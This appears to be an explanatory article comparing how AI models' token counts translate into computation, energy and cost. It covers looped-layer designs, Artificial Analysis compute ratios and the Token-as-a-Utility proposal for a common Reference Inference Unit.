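Inkling 2 Mini writes 38% more tokens than Qwen for the same score but does much less computation, so which model ranks as more efficient depends on whether tokens or computation are counted. Differences between the two companies' tokenizers may account for some of the 38%, since gaps of 20% to 50% are common.

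A score of 20 is low. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of the index with harder tests, on which the best model then scored 58. The original Inkling and Inkling-Small scored 41 and 40 on an older version, so those scores aren't on the same scale.

The loops reduce Inkling 2 Mini's computational advantage over Qwen but don't remove it. The rule of thumb would put Qwen's computation at 5.7 times Inkling's if Inkling is counted as having 3.4 billion parameters, and at 3.6 times with the 5.4 billion figure that accounts for the loops. The advantage comes from Inkling 2 Mini's mixture-of-experts design, since Qwen is dense.

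### Why the published ratio is 2.8

Artificial Analysis puts the difference in computation at about 2.8 times, not 3.6. It describes its measure as active parameters × tokens. The 38% comparison is explicitly about output tokens, but "tokens" in the formula could include input tokens too.

A different parameter count is an unlikely explanation. Output tokens alone would give 2.8 only if Inkling 2 Mini had about 7 billion active parameters, but Artificial Analysis itself gives 5.4 billion.

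A third model in the comparison, Nanbeige4.3-33B, scored the same and wrote about 158,000 tokens per task. The simple product gives it 6.4 times Inkling's computation, but Artificial Analysis reports about 5. Because the published ratios for both other models are a little over 20% below the simple product, the gap probably comes from something in Inkling 2 Mini's own total, such as a large amount of input.

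The prices support this. Artificial Analysis used prices of $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.015 per million cached input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, 152,000 output tokens cost less than $0.08. If the $0.59 per task covers only tokens, the other $0.51 paid for input. That would buy 3.4 million tokens with no caching, or 34 million if all of them came from the cache. The model would then have read between 23 and 226 tokens for each one it wrote.

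If the measure includes input, a ratio of 2.8 means that Inkling 2 Mini processed about 1.8 times as many total tokens as Qwen, but produced 1.4 times as many output tokens. It might have taken more turns and so reprocessed its history more often. Using totals for the whole index instead of per-task averages could also lower the ratio a little, as it did for Inkling and Inkling-Small.

So neither 2.8 nor 3.6 is a precise estimate of the computation for a whole task. If the firm's total includes cached input, it counts tokens that the network didn't process again. If 90% of Inkling 2 Mini's input came from the cache, the $0.51 would have paid for about 18 million input tokens, of which 1.8 million needed fresh processing, still 12 times the number of output tokens. Ma (2026) notes in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that every extra pass in a loop adds computation both when a model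 reads a prompt and when it writes.

The ranking is much more reliable than the ratio because Qwen uses five times as many weights per token. By the rule of thumb, Inkling 2 Mini would have to process more than five times as many tokens as Qwen to do more computation.

### Fewer tokens than what?

Thinking Machines states that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. This claim is about the effect of looping on a given model, so it is consistent with the Qwen comparison. A looped model may still write more tokens than another company's model.

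The evidence comes from a research version of the model that can run with different numbers of loops. Thinking Machines found that the model's written reasoning got shorter as the number of loops went up. The model could also do more without writing any reasoning. The company measured this as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a reasoning test where each step depends on the last, scores kept improving up to ten loops, twice the number used in training.

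Shorter output doesn't always mean less computation. On Inkling 2 Mini's figures, going from one pass to three raises the arithmetic per token by 59%, so the output has to shrink by more than 37% before total computation falls. With 20% fewer tokens, three passes would still take 27% more computation than one.

Constantin reports that Thinking Machines measured computation directly when it compared the looped model with a version without loops. The version without loops took 7.5% less computation to train but needed 140% more at run time to match the looped model's results. By this measure, looping cut the run-time computation needed for the same quality by more than half.

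But the two versions may have differed in more than the loops. Removing the loops from the same network would cut the arithmetic per token by 37%, so a training cost only 7.5% lower suggests that the unlooped version was larger, was trained on more text or was compensated in some other way. The developer was also testing its own design. Still, the test is better evidence for looping than the comparison with Qwen, which differs from Inkling 2 Mini in its training, tokenizer and whole architecture.

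Extra internal computation doesn't always shorten the output. Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment with a related method, in which a 1-billion-parameter model passed its final internal state for one token on to the next. The model wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

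### Earlier looped models

Reusing layers goes back at least to the 2018 Universal Transformer, which applied a single layer repeatedly. Raschka covers two more recent models that differ widely in how much they loop: a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 by Geiping and colleagues, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026.

| Model | Distinct layers | Repetition | Layer passes per token |
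|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 8 | Middle 4 run 8, 32 or 64 times | 36, 132 or 260 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | All run twice | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | Middle 12 run three times | 48 |

Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during training so that users can choose the number when they run the model. A token takes about seven times as many layer passes at 64 loops as at 8, even though the weights and tokenizer are the same. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off after about eight loops, while those on maths word problems and coding continued to improve with more.

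Their model can also stop early on a token once another loop barely changes its prediction. Mixture-of-Recursions, another 2025 design, uses a small router to give each token one, two or three passes. In these designs, the computation per token varies even within a single reply, so no fixed factor converts the token count into FLOP.

Nanbeige always makes two passes, which Raschka says takes almost twice the computation of one. The total is less than double because about a quarter of the 3 billion parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers and the layer that scores the vocabulary, which run only once. Excluding the table, which needs almost no arithmetic, a token uses about 2.6 billion weights with one pass. With two, it uses 4.9 billion, or 1.9 times as many, counting repeated weights twice. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved results only slightly and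 made training slower and less stable.

Looping saves memory for weights but not necessarily for the stored results of earlier tokens. A layer's inputs differ on each pass, so each pass normally needs its own stored results. Nanbeige's 22 layers therefore need as much memory for these results as 44 ordinary layers. When the developers tried sharing the results between passes, the model got worse.

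Ma found a way to reduce this storage. After enough passes, the loop's outputs can settle near a fixed point, where another pass hardly changes them. The model can then store only the results of the last pass. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to work this way, with a store one-third the size, got the same average score as one with ordinary looped training and a full store.

### What is known about Astra

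The statement that GPT-6 Astra repeats layers comes from press reports. Shortly before its release in September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI uses the method for a portion of the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Their response implies that Astra uses some looping, but OpenAI hasn't published which layers repeat or how often.

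OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another to produce a token.

If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could make up to about 200 layer passes per token. Those passes could come from 200 different layers, 100 layers that each run twice, or 50 that each run four times. Raschka points out that the statement is compatible with looping but doesn't confirm it, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping.

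Pachocki's statement rules out extreme looping, such as 64 passes through most of a network as deep as GPT-4. The computation per token could still be more than twice GPT-4's, because a model can also do more work in each layer by making the layers wider or using more experts.

Raschka argues that looping is a small change with an effect similar to using a larger model. Running 22 layers twice is much like running 44 different layers, except that the model needs to store only half as many. Looping and using a larger model both add computation before each token, and both can reduce how much reasoning a model has to write. His example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, although neither model is known for looping. Astra also uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, though not at every effort setting. Raschka attributes most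 of Astra's performance to better training and data.

A model that repeats its layers is comparable to a larger model in computation but not in knowledge. Thinking Machines found that more loops improved its research model's results on long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge, because loops add no weights for storing facts. Doubling the number of distinct layers would add such weights.

Press coverage has also described looping as a way to save computation. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Adding loops to a given network always increases the work per token, so a looped model can save computation only if it needs fewer tokens or replaces a network that does more work per token.

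*SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, made a stricter comparison. Its looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice, but their layers were narrower, so they used about as much computation per token as ordinary models. They also had more experts, which kept the total number of parameters equal. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. This saving is much smaller than those Kahn cites, and it applies to training the model rather than running it.

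For Astra, the missing information makes token counts even harder to convert into computation. Suppose it had 100 billion active parameters. Each token would take about 200 billion FLOP without loops, or 300 billion if half of those parameters ran twice. Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens on the Intelligence Index tasks described earlier, so each task would take 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP without loops and 8.1 × 10¹⁵ with them. Even if the parameter count leaked, the actual computation could be 50% higher than an estimate that assumed no loops.

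## A proposal for a common unit: Token-as-a-Utility

OpenAI could supply the missing facts about Astra. *Token-as-a-Utility*, a November 2026 proposal by researchers based mainly at Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman in Malaysia, describes how companies with such facts could convert tokens from different models into one unit. China's three mobile operators already sell monthly token allowances that resemble data plans. A gigabyte is the same amount of data on any website, but the computing work a million tokens requires depends on the model and on how busy its server is.

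### How much the cost of a token varies

The researchers first ran 16 tokenizers on 1,012 sentences translated into 18 languages to measure how token counts vary when the content stays the same. Tamil took 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's.

Token counts varied much less for code. On 146 problems with solutions in 24 programming languages, the least compact of ten tokenizers used 1.09 to 1.21 times as many tokens as the most compact, depending on the language. The real range is probably wider, because Willison's Python file took 27% more tokens after Anthropic changed its tokenizer.

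The larger effect comes from sharing hardware. A server usually writes replies to many requests at once. To produce the next token of each reply, it reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for every request. It also reads each request's own stored results for earlier tokens. The memory traffic for one output token is therefore

traffic per token = W/n + K

where W is the size of the weights, n is the number of requests sharing the server and K is the size of one request's stored results.

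Llama-3.1-8B at 8-bit precision has about 8 gigabytes of weights, and its stored results for 2,048 tokens of text take up about 0.27 gigabytes. A request that has the server to itself moves 8.27 gigabytes per output token. If 70 requests share the server, each moves about 0.38 gigabytes per output token. With more exact figures, *Token-as-a-Utility* puts the difference at 22.5-fold. This figure is calculated from the model's dimensions and hardware specifications, and other plausible settings give 10- to 48-fold.

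The 22.5-fold difference is in hardware time per token, not in thinking, because memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes. Each token takes the same arithmetic with the same weights, about 16 billion FLOP, whether the request runs alone or with 69 others. A user could ask the same question at a quiet hour and a busy one and get the same answer with the same token count, but the quiet-hour answer would take far more hardware time.

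Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured a similar effect in dollars. On the same rented processors, Mixtral-8×7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Across six combinations of model and precision, tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at the lightest load as at full load. Unlike the memory calculation, these figures include rent for time when the processors were underused.

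Processing requests together saves less energy per token when each request has a long context. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured this for ten-token replies. Processing 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when each request had 512 tokens of context, but by a factor of only 1.17 when each had about 4,000.

### Why no meter can be exact

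An ideal meter for these services would satisfy three conditions. The charges for separate requests would add up to the total, no charge would depend on who else was using the server, and the total would match the resources used. *Token-as-a-Utility* proves that no meter can satisfy all three when requests share hardware.

Suppose the Llama server runs 32 identical requests together. Producing one token for each moves 8 + 32 × 0.27 = 16.6 gigabytes. If the server runs the requests one after another, producing the same 32 tokens moves 32 × 8.27 = 265 gigabytes, 16 times as much. A meter that adds up a charge for each request, regardless of other users' requests, gives the same total in both cases, so it can't match the resources used in both.

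The proposal therefore uses a fixed unit for comparing and budgeting, the Reference Inference Unit (RIU), which does not depend on how busy the server was. The operator then applies a separate correction for the actual load.

### From tokens to RIUs

One RIU is the work of generating one token with Llama-3.1-8B at 8-bit precision, with 2,048 tokens of text before it and 32 requests sharing the processor. On the researchers' hardware, this used 0.242 joules.

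To convert a request to any other model, the meter makes two estimates. Arithmetic is the main limit on reading new input, so the meter counts FLOP with the rule of thumb and adds attention. For writing, it counts gigabytes with the traffic formula, keeping n at 32. It divides each amount by the processor's speed to get seconds, then divides the total by the seconds the reference token takes. Leaving out images, the result has this form:

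RIUs ≈ c + a₁ × I + a₂ × I² + b × G + m × (C × G + G²/2)

I is the number of new input tokens, G is the number of generated tokens (including reasoning) and C is the length of the text before the first generated token. The other letters are constants for each model that cover the fixed overhead per request (c), applying the weights to the input (a₁), attention over the input (a₂), each output token's share of reading the weights (b), and reading the stored results (m).

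Because of the last term, a token that Llama writes after 8,192 tokens of text counts as about 2.5 RIUs instead of 1. Its share of the weights is still 0.25 gigabytes, but the stored results have grown to 1.07 gigabytes.

Because of the last term, cached input also takes more resources than its usual price reflects. The server has to read a cached token's stored results for every token it writes. For a 420-token reply, the researchers calculated that a cached input token takes 64% of the resources of an uncached one, and they measured 58%. Providers often charge a tenth of the normal price or less for cached input.

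Mixture-of-experts models need an adjustment because requests that share a server use different experts. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the server read 4.1 gigabytes of weights per round for one request and 13.2 gigabytes for 64 requests. The number of parameters active for a single token would not predict that increase.

The RIU uses each model's own token count because each of those tokens takes a forward pass. Tamil speakers would therefore still pay more on a model that splits Tamil into many tokens. Recounting with a reference tokenizer would measure the amount of text rather than the computation.

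### How closely the unit follows the hardware

The researchers simulated five customers sharing four models, using timings from three graphics processors. They compared each customer's share of the bill with that customer's share of processor time. The table shows the price the most overcharged customer paid per unit of processor time, divided by the price the most undercharged customer paid.

| Billing method | Overcharge ratio |
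|---|---|
| Input and output tokens at one flat rate | 7.36 |
| Each model's list prices | 5.05 |
| RIUs | 2.39 |
| RIUs corrected for server load | 1.06 |

The simulation uses the same hardware description as the RIU, which favours the proposal. In eight short runs on real processors, the load-corrected estimate stayed within 9% of the measured energy for Llama but was up to 26% off for gpt-oss-20b. Without the correction, the error for Llama reached 70.5%.

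In the simulation, a simpler method that fitted rates to each model's past traffic on the same server did almost as well while the load stayed the same, with ratios of 1.07 to 1.19. When the load changed, the ratios rose to between 1.48 and 1.66. An operator with steady traffic might therefore not need the full scheme.

### Units that cloud companies already use

Google and Microsoft already convert tokens into units of capacity for customers who reserve it. Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* counts an output token from Gemini 3.8 Flash as five input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one. Microsoft says one unit of capacity can handle 1,200 input tokens a minute on GPT-5.5 and 23,750 on GPT-5 mini. One input token on GPT-5.5 therefore takes up as much reserved capacity as about 20 on GPT-5 mini.

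These rates are the closest thing to an official conversion between closed models, but they don't reveal the models' sizes. Microsoft usually sets the weight of an output token to match its price, and its speed targets also differ between models. The two companies also count cached input differently, with Microsoft counting it as zero.

### How many small-model samples equal one large one

A shorter formula is enough for comparing computation alone. Wang and colleagues use one in *AgentTTS* to convert budgets into samples from a small model. It applies the rule of thumb but counts the prompt once per model, because all of a model's samples can use the same stored results. For two models on the same task, the formula simplifies to

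small-model samples = r × S + (r − 1) × P/G

where r is the large model's parameter count divided by the small model's, S is the number of large-model samples, P is the length of the prompt and G is the length of each sample.

For a 128-token prompt and 64-token samples, the ratio of prompt length to sample length, P/G, is 2. If one model has 70 billion parameters and another has 3 billion, the ratio of their sizes, r, is 23.3. The small model can then generate 23.3 + 22.3 × 2 ≈ 68 samples, or 4,352 tokens, with the computation the large model uses to generate one 64-token sample.

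Based on parameter counts alone, the number would be only 23 samples. The other 45 come from the prompt, which takes the large model 23 times as much computation to read. With 2,048-token samples, the prompt matters much less, and the number drops to 24.

The formula leaves out attention, so it doesn't suit agents with long histories. It also leaves out the final step, in which the small model reads all its samples and merges them into one answer. Reading 4,352 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as writing them, so including this step would reduce the number of samples from 68 to about 34.

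FLOP counts can also overstate the energy used by extra samples, because samples that run together share each reading of the weights. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), going from one sample to eight with a Phi-3 model roughly doubled the energy per question, from 631 to 1,286 joules, although the per-token figures imply that the model generated about eight times as many tokens.

### Two invented models

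Suppose the usage record for a task shows 60,000 output tokens for model A and 20,000 for model B. B makes four attempts of equal length in parallel, but its record covers only the one it returns. The last column shows whether outsiders could know each figure for a closed model.

| | Model A | Model B | Known for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported output tokens | 60,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
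| Characters per token | 3 | 4.5 | Only for visible text |
| Text in the reported output | 180,000 characters | 90,000 characters | Only for visible text |
| Parallel attempts | 1 | 4 | Often not |
| Tokens generated in all attempts | 60,000 | 80,000 | Often not |
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | Usually not |
| FLOP to write the output | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | Usually not |

A's reported token count is three times B's, and twice B's after the tokenizer correction. Across all attempts, however, B uses a third more tokens than A. After also accounting for active parameters, B's computation is 5.3 times A's.

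The tokenizer correction is only for comparing amounts of text, so the FLOP estimate uses each model's own token count. Converting both outputs to characters before multiplying by parameter count would wrongly make B's computation eight times A's.

The reversed order doesn't suit every purpose. A still followed the longer single chain of reasoning. A could also take more hardware time than B if A ran almost alone on its server while B ran on a busy one, because a factor of 5.3 is well below the 22.5-fold effect of sharing a server.

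Outsiders can sometimes work out which model did more computation even when some inputs are secret. Suppose A is open and B is closed. If B made one attempt, it did less computation than A only if it has fewer than 30 billion active parameters. If it made four, the threshold is 7.5 billion. Someone who is confident that B has more than 30 billion active parameters can therefore conclude that B did more computation, without knowing how many attempts it made.

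The example leaves out input and repeated layers, which would need their own corrections. Artificial Analysis' compute measure also needs a published parameter count.

### Equal computation, different results

For open models, researchers can avoid most of these conversions by measuring electricity. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) did this for 86 models on seven benchmarks, with the processors fully loaded. Ranking the models by generated tokens instead of by energy use put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Two Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

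Changing the hardware changed how much energy the models used but hardly affected their ranking (ρ = 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings). Energy can therefore be a stable basis for comparison if everyone measures it under the same conditions. But energy use is a poor indicator of answer quality. With reasoning on, Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 and used about 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which scored 79.5 with reasoning off.

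The RIU deliberately excludes quality. *Token-as-a-Utility* proposes that contracts specify separately which models are good enough to answer a request. This is also difficult. When the researchers tried to sort their models into three quality classes using 199 test questions, they could separate the weakest class but couldn't rank the other two.

The samples in *AgentTTS* aren't interchangeable either, even when they take equal computation. The paper found that with the same number of FLOPs, large models were better at finding relevant passages, while small models were often better at answering from good passages. On one set of questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with about ten samples, and more didn't reliably help because merging them became harder.

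*PANINI-DR* (2026) reports a similar result for research agents. Eight runs of an agent called SLEUTH, combined by vote, used 1.12 times as much computation as the PANINI-DR agent on 150 questions. SLEUTH got 64.7% right and PANINI-DR got 73.3%. Using a perfect checker instead of a vote to choose among the eight runs would have raised SLEUTH's score only to 70.0%.
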